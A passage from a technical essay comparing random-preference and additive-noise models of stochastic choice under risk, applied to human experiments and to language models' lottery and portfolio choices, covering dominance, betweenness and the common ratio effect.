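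So the texts determined the winning answer but not the whole ranking, which is evidence against treating each text as an ordering. This evidence is indirect, because the small probabilities left for the losing answers may not predict what the model would choose if the winner were unavailable. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) comes closer to observing drawn orderings. It sampled ten long answers to each question and inferred a ranking of values from each one. The rankings correlated significantly with one another for most models, but had low consistency for OLMo 7B. Some of the disagreement may come from the method of inferring values from text.

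Reasoning doesn't necessarily produce more variety. Foster also told models to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as one third. When the probabilities were unequal, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose the less likely letter in 1,450 of 3,840 replies when it answered at once, but in only 46 after reasoning. Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 never chose it after reasoning. This could mean less noise or an urn dominated by one ordering. Buchanan and Foster's comparison suggests that reasoning changes more than the noise. With reasoning, κ for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.039 to 0.182, so its choices became more decisive. Less noise alone would not have changed β, but β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050.

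### Why changing the temperature doesn't help

A natural experiment would be to lower the temperature and see whether the variation disappears. For one-token answers this can't separate the accounts, because the result follows from the softmax formula:

log odds at temperature τ = (z(a) − z(b))/τ

A 70 to 30 split at a temperature of 1 becomes about 85 to 15 at 0.5 and 60 to 40 at 2. At zero the model always answers B. These changes are the same whether the logits encode one noisy valuation or the shares of bold and cautious investors. Foster found that higher temperatures pushed one-token answers towards one half, as the formula requires under either account. If several tokens count as the same label, such as "A" with and without a space before it, the rescaling is slightly more complicated, but the original logits still determine it completely.

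Temperature, which the researcher chooses, can even change whether an urn fits. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60 per cent of the time, at a temperature of 1. An urn can produce this, although no set of fixed values can. At a temperature of 0.5, the same logits raise each figure to 69 per cent. In any urn that matched the figures for A over B and B over C, A would rank above C in at least 38 per cent of draws. But the model picks A over C only 31 per cent of the time, so no urn fits.

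When the model reasons before answering, temperature also changes the reasoning it writes, so the answer probabilities no longer follow the simple rule. Sampling the reasoning normally and then taking the most likely answer token would remove the randomness from sampling the answer, leaving only the variation between reasoning texts. This would help show where the randomness arises, but not that the texts contain coherent rankings.

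### Why no option has zero probability

Softmax gives every token with a finite logit a positive probability. Under the random-preference model, a chooser never picks b over a if every ordering in the urn ranks a above b, but a language model sampling from the full softmax will sometimes do so. An unrestricted urn can account for those choices by giving a little weight to orderings that rank b above a. If the urn excludes such orderings, for example by requiring every ordering to respect dominance, the random-preference model needs a tremble.

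A constant tremble only approximates softmax sampling. It gives every option that the urn rules out the same probability, ω/2. At a temperature of 1, softmax gives an option five logits behind its rival a probability of about 0.7 per cent, and one ten logits behind about 0.005 per cent. A researcher can read this difference from the logits, but one who counts answers would need about 22,000 repetitions to expect a single choice of the option ten logits behind.

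The floor disappears when the temperature is zero, when the software blocks tokens, or when it cuts off unlikely ones. Top-p sampling, a common way to cut off unlikely tokens, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.65, the model in the first example would always answer B. Buchanan and Foster turned this truncation off because it breaks the Gumbel-max identity over the full vocabulary.

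## How often should a worse option be chosen under each account?

Softmax sampling gives every option some probability, so even a very reliable language model will occasionally pick something plainly worse, as people do. The two accounts differ on how the rate of such choices should change as the worse option gets worse. Lotteries are useful for comparing the accounts because one lottery can be worse than another whatever the chooser's attitude to risk.

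### When one lottery dominates another

One lottery first-order stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level and a better chance of reaching at least one. Here is an example with two lotteries, G and H.

| Lottery | Nothing | €50 | €120 | Chance of at least €50 | Chance of at least €120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 20% | 30% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
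| H | 25% | 35% | 40% | 75% | 40% |

G dominates H, even though H is more likely to pay exactly €50. The gap in expected utility is

EU(G) − EU(H) = 0.05 × [u(50) − u(0)] + 0.10 × [u(120) − u(50)].

Both bracketed terms are positive for anyone who prefers more money to less, so attitude to risk changes the size of the gap but not its sign.

The same holds in rank-dependent theory, a rival to expected utility in which people distort probabilities. It applies an increasing function w to the chance of reaching each payoff level, so the 0.05 and 0.10 above become w(0.80) − w(0.75) and w(0.50) − w(0.40), which are still positive. A researcher can therefore allow for many such distortions and still keep dominance.

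### Predictions at different margins

In the simplest kind of dominated pair, both lotteries pay €120 or nothing, and one has a better chance of paying. The margin is the difference between those chances.

If every ordering in the urn respects dominance, the random-preference model predicts that the chooser never takes the worse lottery, however small the margin. Adding a tremble with probability ω raises the worse lottery's share to ω/2 at every margin. With additive noise, the share falls as the margin d grows, and the logit model puts it at 1/(1 + exp(d/τ)). Here d is also the expected utility gap, because the utility of nothing is set to 0 and that of €120 to 1. The table uses τ = 0.05 and ω = 0.02.

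| Margin (percentage points) | Additive noise | Random preference | Random preference with tremble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 26.9% | 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 11.9% | 0 | 1% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 0 | 1% |
| 40 | 0.03% | 0 | 1% |

An error rate of about 1 per cent on a single easy pair is compatible with either account. At a margin of 40 points, additive noise even produces fewer errors than a tremble. How fast the error rate falls as the margin widens is better evidence. Additive noise predicts a steep fall from nearly one half, while random preference with a constant tremble predicts no change. A model with both noise and a tremble would fall steeply and then level off at 1 per cent, so the two accounts' predictions differ most at small margins. The comparison is simpler for an open-weight language model. The log odds of the better lottery should rise in proportion to the margin under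 logit noise and stay the same under a tremble.

Each prediction depends on an auxiliary assumption. A random preference model would also produce fewer errors as the margin grows if a few of its orderings ignored a one-point difference. The same pattern would appear if trembles became more likely when options were hard to compare, though such a tremble is hardly distinguishable from noise. An error rate that stayed flat as the margin grew would be hard to explain with additive noise, while a falling rate would count against random preference only in the strict form where every draw respects dominance.

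### What people do when the dominance is obvious

Leonard Savage recognized early on a problem with noise models, which *Reconciling Dominance and Stochastic Transitivity in Random Binary Choice* (Ryan, 2020) explains. If only the utility gap between two options matters, then people must choose the better option as reliably as they choose a dominating option in any other pair with the same gap, even when neither option in the first pair dominates the other.

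Some arithmetic shows how tight this constraint is. Suppose someone facing a five-point margin picks the better lottery 99 times in 100. Under logit, the utility gap is then about 4.6 times the noise scale. Suppose the same person, asked an ordinary question twice, switches answers 20 per cent of the time, which is within the range that Loomes and colleagues call common. They must then pick their favourite about 89 per cent of the time, which implies a gap of about 2.1 times the noise scale. That gap is equivalent to only 2.2 extra percentage points' chance of €120. One ordinary choice might be that finely balanced, but it is hard to believe that most are.

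The human data go against the simple noise model here. Ryan cites Loomes and Sugden's *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice* (1998) for the finding that people very rarely choose transparently dominated options. In *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk* (2012), Butler, Isoni and Loomes report that the basic Fechner model implies many more dominance violations than experimenters usually observe, drawing on the 1998 paper and a later one by Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden. Butler and his coauthors also conclude from the 1998 results that a constant error rate is inadequate as the only source of randomness in most circumstances.

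That later paper, *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice* (2002), compared the accounts using two samples of 46 people, with each person making 90 choices between pairs of lotteries. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden fitted models with random preferences, Fechner noise and trembles, in various combinations with expected utility and rank-dependent theory. The best-fitting model combined rank-dependent theory with random preferences and a tremble. Trembles became rarer as participants gained experience, so "constant" means constant across options, not over time.

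This is probably the best single piece of human evidence for random preference, but it ranks the models by their fit to all the problems together, so dominance only partly explains the result. The argument from dominance is also more about how often people make errors than about how the error rate changes with the margin. Noise large enough to explain ordinary switching would produce more blunders than people make. Because people blunder so rarely, an experimenter would need a very large number of choices to tell whether the rate falls as the margin grows.

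### Disguised dominance

People do much worse when the dominance is harder to see. A pair of lotteries that hides it can be built from one that pays €100 with a 90 per cent chance and €10 otherwise. Turning half of the €10 outcomes into €15 gives a better lottery, and turning a small part of the original's €100 outcomes into €90 gives a worse one.

| Lottery | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Improved | 90% chance of €100, 5% chance of €15, 5% chance of €10 |
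| Worsened | 85% chance of €100, 5% chance of €90, 10% chance of €10 |

The improved lottery dominates, but at a glance it has one large payoff and two small ones, while the other has two large payoffs and one small one. Ryan acknowledges that a substantial proportion of participants choose the dominated option in some lottery pairs, and cites Birnbaum and Navarrete's *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories* (1998). He knows of only one paper, unpublished, that finds significant violations when the dominance is transparent.

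A small constant tremble can't explain why errors would be rare when dominance is obvious and common when it is disguised. The random-preference account has to add either trembles that depend on how confusing the pair is or drawn preferences that sometimes violate dominance.

Additive noise predicts many errors on disguised pairs when their utility gaps are small, as they often are, but it predicts just as many on transparent pairs with the same gap. If utility is proportional to money, the gap in the invented pair is only €0.75, about the same as between a 90 per cent chance of €100 and an 89.2 per cent chance, with €10 otherwise. If people err often on the first pair and hardly ever on the second, the gap can't explain the difference. And if a person chooses the dominated lottery more than half the time, neither account can explain it with values or orderings that respect dominance, since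 noise with a symmetric effect and trembles can each produce an error rate of at most one half.

Disguised pairs are therefore useful for studying how choosers read lotteries, but they are poor for separating the two accounts, and transparent pairs are better for that.

### Replies from the noise side

Ryan responds by proposing a weaker condition for noise models, Weak Transparent Dominance, which applies only to lotteries over the best and worst prizes. It requires the probability of choosing the better lottery to depend only on the difference in their chances of the best prize. For example, a person must choose a 55 per cent chance over a 50 per cent chance as often as they choose 25 per cent over 20. The condition allows someone to never choose the worse lottery, or to choose it fairly often when the difference is small. Ryan doubts that any realistic experiment could reject the condition,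 because people make these errors so rarely.

He then proves that choice probabilities that meet this condition, along with a mild technical one, fit a Fechner model exactly when they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Dominance errors alone therefore don't refute the noise account. The trouble is what transitivity requires of a chooser who makes very few of them. Consider three options:

- a 55 per cent chance of €120
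- a 50 per cent chance of €120
- a certain €50

Suppose the chooser picks the 55 per cent chance over the 50 per cent chance 99 times in 100, and is evenly split between the 50 per cent chance and the certain €50. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires the chooser to pick the 55 per cent chance over the certain €50 at least 99 times in 100, so adding five percentage points to the chance of winning would turn an even split into a near certainty.

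Under random expected utility, the extra five points change the choice only in draws where the utility of €50 lies between 0.50 and 0.55, again on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for €120. If a tenth of draws fall in that range, the lottery's share of choices rises from 50 to 60 per cent. This seems a much more natural pattern for a person who is torn about risk but certain that 55 is more than 50. Ryan concludes that the viability of Fechner models of lottery choice depends almost entirely on whether strong stochastic transitivity holds.

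Other theorists let the noise depend on the pair of lotteries being compared. In *A Model of Probabilistic Choice Satisfying First-Order Stochastic Dominance* (2011), Pavlo Blavatskyy compares two lotteries against two others, one that dominates both and one dominated by both, each as close to the originals as possible. If one of the original lotteries dominates the other, the two added lotteries are the same as the originals, and the model can treat this as a special case in which no errors occur. Wilcox's contextual utility also adjusts the noise to the choice, but in a different way.

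There is independent evidence for noise that belongs to the pair. Butler and colleagues gave 138 students choices involving two bets. The long shot offered a 25 per cent chance of £40, and the safer bet offered either a 90 or a 65 per cent chance of £10, depending on the participant. The researchers paired each bet with four certain amounts, from £4 to £10, and with four lotteries offering a 10 to 25 per cent chance of £60, and participants faced every pair at least three times. If each bet carries its own independent noise, the noisier bet should be noisier against both sets of alternatives. Instead, the safer bet appeared less noisy than the long shot against the certain amounts and more noisy against the £60 lotteries.

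Butler and colleagues found that Blavatskyy's model could reproduce these patterns but Wilcox's couldn't. Random preferences could too, with no special adjustment, because cautious and bold people mostly agree when they compare a safe bet with a certain sum, but not when they compare a safe bet with a very risky one. The repaired noise models may well be right, but much of the repair builds in what random preference already implies.

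### Language models and dominated portfolios

Buchanan and Foster ran the nearest thing to a dominance test on language models. Their monotonicity index uses pairs of portfolios in which one has both a higher expected return and a lower risk. A model scores 1 on a pair if it gives the better portfolio the higher probability, and 0 otherwise. All twelve models, seven open-weight and five commercial (from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), scored 1.000.

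This is good evidence that the models understand the question. It doesn't show which account is right, because a model that picks the better portfolio 51 per cent of the time scores the same as one that picks it 99.9 per cent of the time. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that their axiom restricts the order of the probabilities but not their level.

Their estimates give some idea of how much the index leaves out. Their formula values a portfolio at its expected return minus βR, where R is the variance plus the squared return. A portfolio with an expected return of 11 per cent and a standard deviation of 25 has an R of 746, and one with a return of 10 and a deviation of 30 has an R of 1,000, so the first is better by 1 + 254β. For Llama 3.1 8B, β is 0.0091 and the difference is 3.32. Multiplying this by the model's κ of 0.0386 gives a logit gap of 0.13, so the worse portfolio gets about 47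 per cent of the choices.

The next table shows the same calculation for all seven open-weight models. The middle pair compares a portfolio with return 14 and deviation 20 to one with return 10 and deviation 30. The wide pair compares the best portfolio in the experiment's grid (return 18, deviation 10) to the worst (return 2, deviation 55).

| Model | κ | β | Worse share, narrow pair | Middle pair | Wide pair |
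|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.0045 | 4.1% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.0033 | 23.8% | 3.3% | under 0.01% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.0031 | 36.5% | 16.4% | 0.06% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.0079 | 32.1% | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.0048 | 41.1% | 27.6% | 1.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.0114 | 40.6% | 30.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.0091 | 46.8% | 42.6% | 17.8% |

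These shares are extrapolated from the fitted formula, since Buchanan and Foster left dominated pairs out of the menus they used for estimation. The shares also depend on the choice of menus. With estimates from randomly drawn pairs, Gemma 4's share for the narrow pair drops from 4.1 to about 1.2 per cent, while that of Llama 3.1 8B hardly changes. The logit formula itself produces the fall from left to right, so whether the models' real error rates fall this way remains an open question.

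Buchanan and Foster report that, across the open-weight models, the log odds had a mean size of 6.1 when one portfolio dominated, 4.2 when higher return came with higher risk, and 1.8 when the fitted formula rated the two as equal. Log odds of 6.1 give the less likely option a probability of about 0.2 per cent, and log odds of 1.8 give it 14 per cent. Additive noise predicts a pattern like this, but so does a model that draws an attitude to risk at random for each choice, because bold and cautious attitudes agree about dominated portfolios and disagree about trade-offs. Separating the accounts requires measuring how the log odds change with the degree of dominance among the dominated pairs. This could be calculated from the recorded logits without running the models again.

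### Why a risk lover might want the worse portfolio

Buchanan and Foster describe the models as respecting stochastic dominance, but a higher mean and a lower standard deviation are not enough for first-order dominance. If returns are normally distributed, the better portfolio in the narrow pair has a 2.5 per cent chance of returning more than 60 per cent, while the worse one has a 4.8 per cent chance. A chooser who cares only about very large gains therefore has a reason to take the worse one. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that a risk-seeking expected-utility maximiser may prefer the riskier portfolio.

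So an urn could contain draws that reverse the ranking, without any noise or tremble. By their formula, the worse portfolio has the higher utility in the narrow pair if β is below −0.0039, in the wide pair if β is below −0.0061, and in the middle pair only if β is below −0.0099. The wide pair is easier to reverse than the middle one because a deviation of 55 is very attractive to a risk lover.

The accounts therefore predict different error rates. Additive noise around a risk-averse valuation produces fewer errors on the wide pair than on the middle one, while an urn in which only β varies produces at least as many. This comparison depends heavily on the quadratic formula for value, which fits the models only roughly, so a test with true first-order dominance would be cleaner.

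### Other tests on language models

Researchers have tested language models on many other requirements of rational choice. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) covers completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, the standard axioms behind expected utility. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) reviews work on these axioms, the coherence of probability judgements and choices from budgets. The review does not report how often models choose a dominated lottery as the margin of dominance varies.

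A few studies come close. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) had models choose repeatedly between two options and learn from the payoffs. In one task, option B paid 8 whenever option A paid 6, and otherwise both paid nothing. In another, half the time B paid 9 and A paid nothing, and the other half A paid 6 and B paid nothing. B dominates A in both tasks, and its prize exceeds A's by more in the second. Yet the models, like people, chose B more often in the first.

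An additive-noise model with values based on each option's own payoffs would have trouble explaining that. But the language models had to discover the payoffs by trial, and in the second task half the trials made B look like a mistake. The study suggests that language models may rely on feedback from the latest trial. The errors could therefore come from how the models learn, and they don't show how a model would choose between lotteries described in full.

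*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) gave models a choice between a gamble and a certain amount. When the gamble had the lower expected value, their rates of taking it ranged from 0.2 per cent for GPT-5 nano to 53.6 per cent for GPT-4o mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 10.8 per cent and GPT-5.2 at 2.6 per cent, so results for one model are a poor guide to another. A risk lover may reasonably take such a gamble, so its lower expected value doesn't make it a dominated option. But GPT-4o mini took gambles with a lower expected value almost as often as gambles with an equal one (56.6 per cent), so its choices hardly responded to the difference in that range.

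Dominance also can't be taken for granted in every model. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped Gemma 2 9B's preferences over lotteries with three possible outcomes and found that the map resembled neither expected utility nor cumulative prospect theory, a version of rank-dependent theory that treats gains and losses differently. Both theories respect dominance. The mismatch doesn't prove that Gemma 2 violates it, but it does make an urn restricted to either theory a doubtful starting point for that model.

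### When more risk aversion means fewer safe choices

Additive noise has a related problem with risk aversion. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018) showed in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that common additive-noise models don't guarantee that a more risk-averse chooser will take the safe option more often.

A chooser can take €50 for certain or a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of €120. A standard utility function for money is u(x) = −exp(−αx)/α, with u(x) = x when α = 0. A higher α means more aversion to risk. The table adds logit noise with τ = 5, first to the expected utilities and then to the lottery's certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount the chooser would find equally good.

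| α | Certainty equivalent of the lottery | Safe share, noise on utility | Safe share, noise on certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €60.00 | 12% | 12% |
| 0.01 | €42.99 | 71% | 80% |
| 0.03 | €22.21 | 87% | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | €6.93 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | €1.39 | 55% | over 99.9% |

With noise on utility, the safe share rises at first as α grows and then drops back towards one half, because this utility function flattens and the gaps between options shrink while the noise stays the same. The last chooser values the lottery at €1.39 but takes it over €50 in 45 per cent of choices. An economist who observed a safe share of 73 per cent couldn't tell whether α was 0.1 or only a little above 0.01. Random preference avoids this problem because the chooser follows each draw of α exactly, so increasing the drawn values can only turn risky choices into safe ones here.

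Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept much of this criticism but think it goes too far. Expected utility has no natural unit, so part of the problem comes from adding noise on an arbitrary scale. Measuring preferences in money removes the problem in the example above. They show that adding noise to certainty equivalents works well with this family of utility functions but fails with another popular family, in which risk aversion depends on the size of the stakes relative to wealth.

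Keffert and Schweizer also question whether safe choices should always become more common as risk aversion rises. Imagine a lottery that pays €10 or €100 with equal chance, and a riskier version in which the €100 is replaced by a coin toss between €80 and €120. A moderately cautious person dislikes the added risk. An extremely cautious person looks almost entirely at the worst outcome, which is €10 in both lotteries, and so is close to indifferent. If choice probabilities depend on strength of preference, that person's choices should split nearly evenly. Keffert and Schweizer argue that requiring safe choices to keep becoming more common would rule out all models except those that ignore strength of preference. They would require the probability of choosing the safer option to rise with risk aversion only where the monetary premium for that option also rises.

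This is a convincing defence of some noise models as tools for measuring risk aversion, but it doesn't address dominance, because noise added to a sum of money still sometimes ranks a worse lottery above a better one. The measurement problem also arises in practice. When Keffert and Schweizer re-estimated risk aversion from an earlier experiment and assumed the same noise on expected utility for everyone, the estimates bunched together in a narrow range. When they allowed each person a separate noise level, the estimates mostly agreed with those from other models, including one with random preferences.

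Buchanan and Foster avoid the flattening by choosing a value formula that is linear in β, but the noise level still differs enormously between language models. They estimate that Llama 3.1 8B has twice the risk aversion of Gemma 4. Yet in a choice between a safer portfolio (return 8, deviation 15) and a riskier one (return 12, deviation 45), the formula predicts that Llama 3.1 8B will take the safer portfolio 62 per cent of the time and Gemma 4 will take it 99.9 per cent of the time.

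## What do choices between lotteries and their mixtures reveal?

Choosers rarely take a dominated lottery, so dominated pairs yield far fewer errors to study than mixtures do. Under expected utility theory, mixing one lottery with the other, or both with the same third lottery, shrinks their difference in expected utility by a known factor and keeps its sign. With additive noise, choice probabilities depend on the size of that difference, whereas a chooser who draws an expected-utility preference at random and follows it responds only to the sign.

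These five lotteries (A and B are no longer the portfolios of earlier examples) will serve throughout:

| Lottery | Nothing | €50 | €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| M, an even mixture of A and B | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| C, a one-in-five chance of playing A | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| D, a one-in-five chance of playing B | 90% | 0 | 10% |

### Betweenness and independence

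Under the independence axiom, someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a mixture of A and a third lottery, L, to a mixture of B and L in the same proportions, because the L part is the same in both. C and D are mixtures of this kind, where L is a certainty of winning nothing.

Betweenness is weaker than independence, requiring only that a mixture of A and B rank between them, or level with both if they are equally good. It follows from independence when L is A or B, since M is A mixed with B, and B is B mixed with itself. Betweenness does not restrict C and D. Several alternatives to expected utility, including weighted utility and disappointment aversion, satisfy betweenness but not independence.

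### Predictions for a mixture

The expected utility of M is the average of the other two, so

EU(A) − EU(M) = EU(M) − EU(B) = ½[EU(A) − EU(B)].

Under random expected utility, any draw that ranks A above B also ranks A above M and M above B, and a draw that prefers B reverses all three rankings. Therefore

P(A,M) = P(M,B) = P(A,B),

and, as before, the chooser never takes the mixture from the menu of all three, ties aside. A tremble changes little, since it leaves the three pair probabilities equal and gives M a third of the trembles.

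Suppose a logit chooser whose values obey expected utility values A two noise units above B. Then P(A,B) is 0.88. M lies one unit below A and one unit above B, so P(A,M) and P(M,B) are both 0.73. When all three are on the menu, their weights are e², e and 1, so the chooser picks A 67 per cent of the time, M about a quarter of the time and B 9 per cent of the time.

The predictions differ more when the mixture is weighted towards A. If M is nine parts A and one part B, the logit chooser values A only 0.2 units more than M and takes A 55 per cent of the time. Random expected utility still predicts 88 per cent.

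From the three-option menu, a logit chooser takes M most often when A and B are equally good, and even then only a third of the time. With any other independent, identically distributed noise, M's share still can't exceed that of the better of A and B. If a chooser takes M more often than both A and B, neither logit nor any other model with such noise is adequate. A very low share for M is weaker evidence against these models, because a logit chooser also takes M only 5 per cent of the time when the utilities of A and B differ by six units.

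### Human tests of betweenness

A person can violate betweenness by choosing M over both A and B, which economists call a quasi-concave pattern, or by choosing both A and B over M, a quasi-convex one. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published an early experiment, *An Experimental Study of Some Stochastic Models for Wagers*, in 1963. Blavatskyy and Feri, in *Violations of betweenness and choice shifts in groups*, count it among four studies that found systematic quasi-concave choices, and cite two others that found systematic quasi-convex ones. A systematic preference for mixtures is evidence against random expected utility, under which nobody should seek them out.

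Later experiments found that people tend to favour a mixture made up mostly of the safer lottery and avoid one made up mostly of the riskier lottery, a pattern Blavatskyy and Feri call a "squiggle". Camerer and Ho (1994), in *Violations of the Betweenness Axiom and Nonlinearity in Probability*, found that violations were widespread and ruled out intransitive preferences as the cause. The violations were less systematic when the experimenters presented the mixture in two stages, as a chance of playing one lottery or the other, instead of as a single list of prizes. Neither a fixed expected utility with noise nor an urn of expected-utility preferences explains that difference, because each prize has the same chance in both versions.

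However, Blavatskyy (2006) argued in *Violations of betweenness or random errors?* that random errors could have produced the violations of betweenness documented in several experiments. The table shows how this can happen with the logit chooser with a gap of two. It gives the chance of each pattern when the chooser compares the mixture with A and with B in separate questions.

| Share of A in the mixture | Noise: mixture beats both | Noise: both beat mixture | Random expected utility: each pattern |
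|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39% | 8% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 8% | 39% | 10.5% |

When the mixture is nearly the same as A, the chooser picks it over A almost half the time and over B most of the time, so it is often chosen over both. The chooser often rejects a mixture that is nearly the same as B, whether the alternative is A or B. If A is the safer lottery, the result is the squiggle, though nobody's values violate expected utility. The pattern reverses for people who prefer the riskier lottery, so this explanation works only if most participants prefer the safer one.

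Random expected utility also produces violations across separate questions, because the chooser draws a new utility function each time. But under random expected utility, the two kinds of violation are equally common whatever the proportions of the mixture. The squiggle is therefore evidence against random expected utility in particular.

A squiggle is much weaker evidence against random preference in general, because rank-dependent preferences can produce one without noise. Blavatskyy and Feri give an example in which the riskier lottery has an 80 per cent chance of a prize with utility 1, and the safer one has a 95 per cent chance of a prize with utility 0.766. With a standard weighting of probabilities, each scores 0.607. A mixture with a 90 per cent chance of the safer lottery scores 0.625, better than either, while one with a 10 per cent chance of it scores 0.603, worse than either.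 The strongest human evidence for random preference, from Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden's 2002 experiment, favours a version in which the preferences drawn are rank-dependent, and these needn't satisfy the mixture equalities.

### Equal steps along a line

Another condition requires equal steps to give equal choice probabilities. M is halfway from A to B, so the steps from A to M and from M to B are equal, and the condition requires P(A,M) = P(M,B). Pavlo Blavatskyy conjectured in 2008 that the general form of this condition, which covers all equal steps between two lotteries, could be used to characterize Fechner models whose values satisfy betweenness but not necessarily independence. Ryan (2017), in *Random Binary Choices that Satisfy Stochastic Betweenness*, calls the condition stochastic betweenness and proves the conjecture false.

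The proof uses two equally good lotteries and a third that is worse than both. It mixes each of the equally good lotteries half and half with the worse one. If equal steps from one lottery toward another give equal choice probabilities, each mixture's value must be midway between the values of the two lotteries in it. The two mixtures must then be equally good, which follows from independence but not from betweenness.

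Applying one of Ryan's value functions to the prizes here shows the failure. It rates A and B at 0.5 each and a certainty of nothing at 0. A half chance of €50 is worth 0.33, and a quarter chance of €120 is worth 0.25. If the choice probability is one half plus half the difference in value, the chooser takes the certain €50 over the half chance of it 58 per cent of the time, and takes the half chance over nothing 67 per cent of the time. The choice probabilities differ even though the chance of €50 differs by 50 percentage points in both comparisons and the chooser's values satisfy betweenness.

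Ryan also shows that, unless the choice probability jumps at the point of indifference, equal steps can give equal probabilities everywhere only if the values obey expected utility. Finding that P(A,M) and P(M,B) differ therefore doesn't refute a model of noise around betweenness preferences. Two of Ryan's replacement conditions can be used to test that model. The first is that A is chosen over M at least half the time exactly when M is chosen over B at least half the time. The second is that equal steps give equal probabilities on the line between the best and worst prizes.

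None of this distinguishes noise from random preference. P(A,M) and P(M,B) are both 0.73 under logit noise around expected utility, and both 0.88 under random expected utility. Lin uses the name "stochastic betweenness" for a different condition, which implies P(A,M) = P(A,B) and does distinguish the two. Lin proves that a random preference model satisfies this condition if every preference in it satisfies betweenness. Fechner noise violates it whenever the chooser isn't indifferent between A and B and a larger utility gap makes the choice more lopsided.

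### Scaled-down lotteries

C gives a one-in-five chance of playing A, and D gives a one-in-five chance of playing B. Under expected utility, the utility gap between C and D is therefore a fifth of the gap between A and B. An expected-utility preference drawn from an urn ranks C and D as it ranks A and B, so P(C,D) stays at 0.88. For the logit chooser, the gap falls from 2 to 0.4, so P(C,D) falls to 0.60.

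Echenique and Tserenjigmid give a more extreme example. A chooser values a certain $10 at 8 and a 90 per cent chance of $30 at 10.8, plus noise drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 for each option. The noise can close a gap of at most 2, and the gap here is 2.8, so the chooser never takes the $10. Cutting both chances to a quarter of their original size shrinks the gap to 0.7, and the chooser then picks the smaller prize 21 per cent of the time.

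People's choices shift when lotteries are scaled down, often by more than noise alone would produce. The common ratio effect is the tendency to choose the safer option in the original pair and the riskier one in the scaled-down pair. In a 1979 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80 per cent of participants chose the certain amount, but 65 per cent chose the riskier lottery once both chances had shrunk. Noise can pull a single chooser's probability of choosing the safer option down towards one half, but not below it.

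### The dispute over the common ratio effect

Whether a shift in choice probabilities counts against expected utility depends on where the randomness comes from. Echenique and Tserenjigmid distinguish a weak test, which requires P(A,B) = P(C,D), from a strong test, which requires only that A beats B at least half the time exactly when C beats D at least half the time. Under additive noise, the weak test is biased because it would count a fall from 0.88 to 0.60 as a violation by someone whose values obey the theory. The weak test is unbiased under random expected utility, and the strong test is unbiased under both.

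Christina McGranaghan and four co-authors (2024) had responded to the bias by asking people for valuations instead of choices. Participants stated the certain amount they found as good as B, and then how much a one-in-five chance would have to pay to be as good as D. Under expected utility, the two amounts are equal. Overall, the valuations showed little sign of a systematic common ratio effect, which seemed to overturn decades of findings.

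Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that noise can distort valuations too. Suppose someone with square-root utility states the sure amount they value as much as a 60 per cent chance of €100, which has an expected utility of 6. If noise adds 2 to this utility or subtracts 2 from it with equal chance, they state €64 or €16, with a mean of €40. Suppose both chances are then halved, so that they state the amount for which a 50 per cent chance is as good as a 30 per cent chance of €100. The same noise is now twice as large relative to expected utility, and they state €100 or €4, with a mean of €52. The means differ by €12 although the person obeys expected utility apart from the noise. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that with suitable noise and risk aversion, expected utility is compatible with any pair of positive mean valuations. Counting how often one valuation exceeds the other avoids this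 problem, but correlated errors can distort that count.

They then applied the strong test to 143 experimental designs collected in a 2023 meta-analysis. The weak test shows a common ratio effect in 79 per cent of the designs. The strong test shows one in 41 per cent and the reverse effect in 7 per cent. In the experiments by McGranaghan and her co-authors, the common ratio effect and its reverse each appear in 10 per cent of cases on the strong test.

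Part of the disagreement is about which choices to test. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a chooser who follows prospect theory, which predicts the common ratio effect, on 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Only 383 produced a reversal, and in all of them the two options in the original pair had nearly equal expected values. Earlier experimenters mostly used pairs like these, whereas McGranaghan and her co-authors tested a wider range.

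However, much of the evidence pools choices across people, which weakens even the strong test. Suppose 60 per cent of participants prefer A to B by three noise units and 40 per cent prefer B to A by twelve. A gets 57 per cent of the choices, but when the chances are cut to a fifth, C, the scaled-down version of A, gets only 42 per cent. The majority choice reverses even though everyone's values satisfy expected utility, because scaling brings the A group's choices closer to coin flips than the B group's.

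Under this explanation, scaling down moves each person's probability towards one half, so nobody's chance of taking C can be less than half their chance of taking A, and the same must hold for the group. In Kahneman and Tversky's data, 80 per cent took A, so at least 40 per cent should have taken C. Only 35 per cent did, but chance might explain a five-point shortfall. The averages across the 143 designs, 67 per cent for A and 48 per cent for C, are well within the limit.

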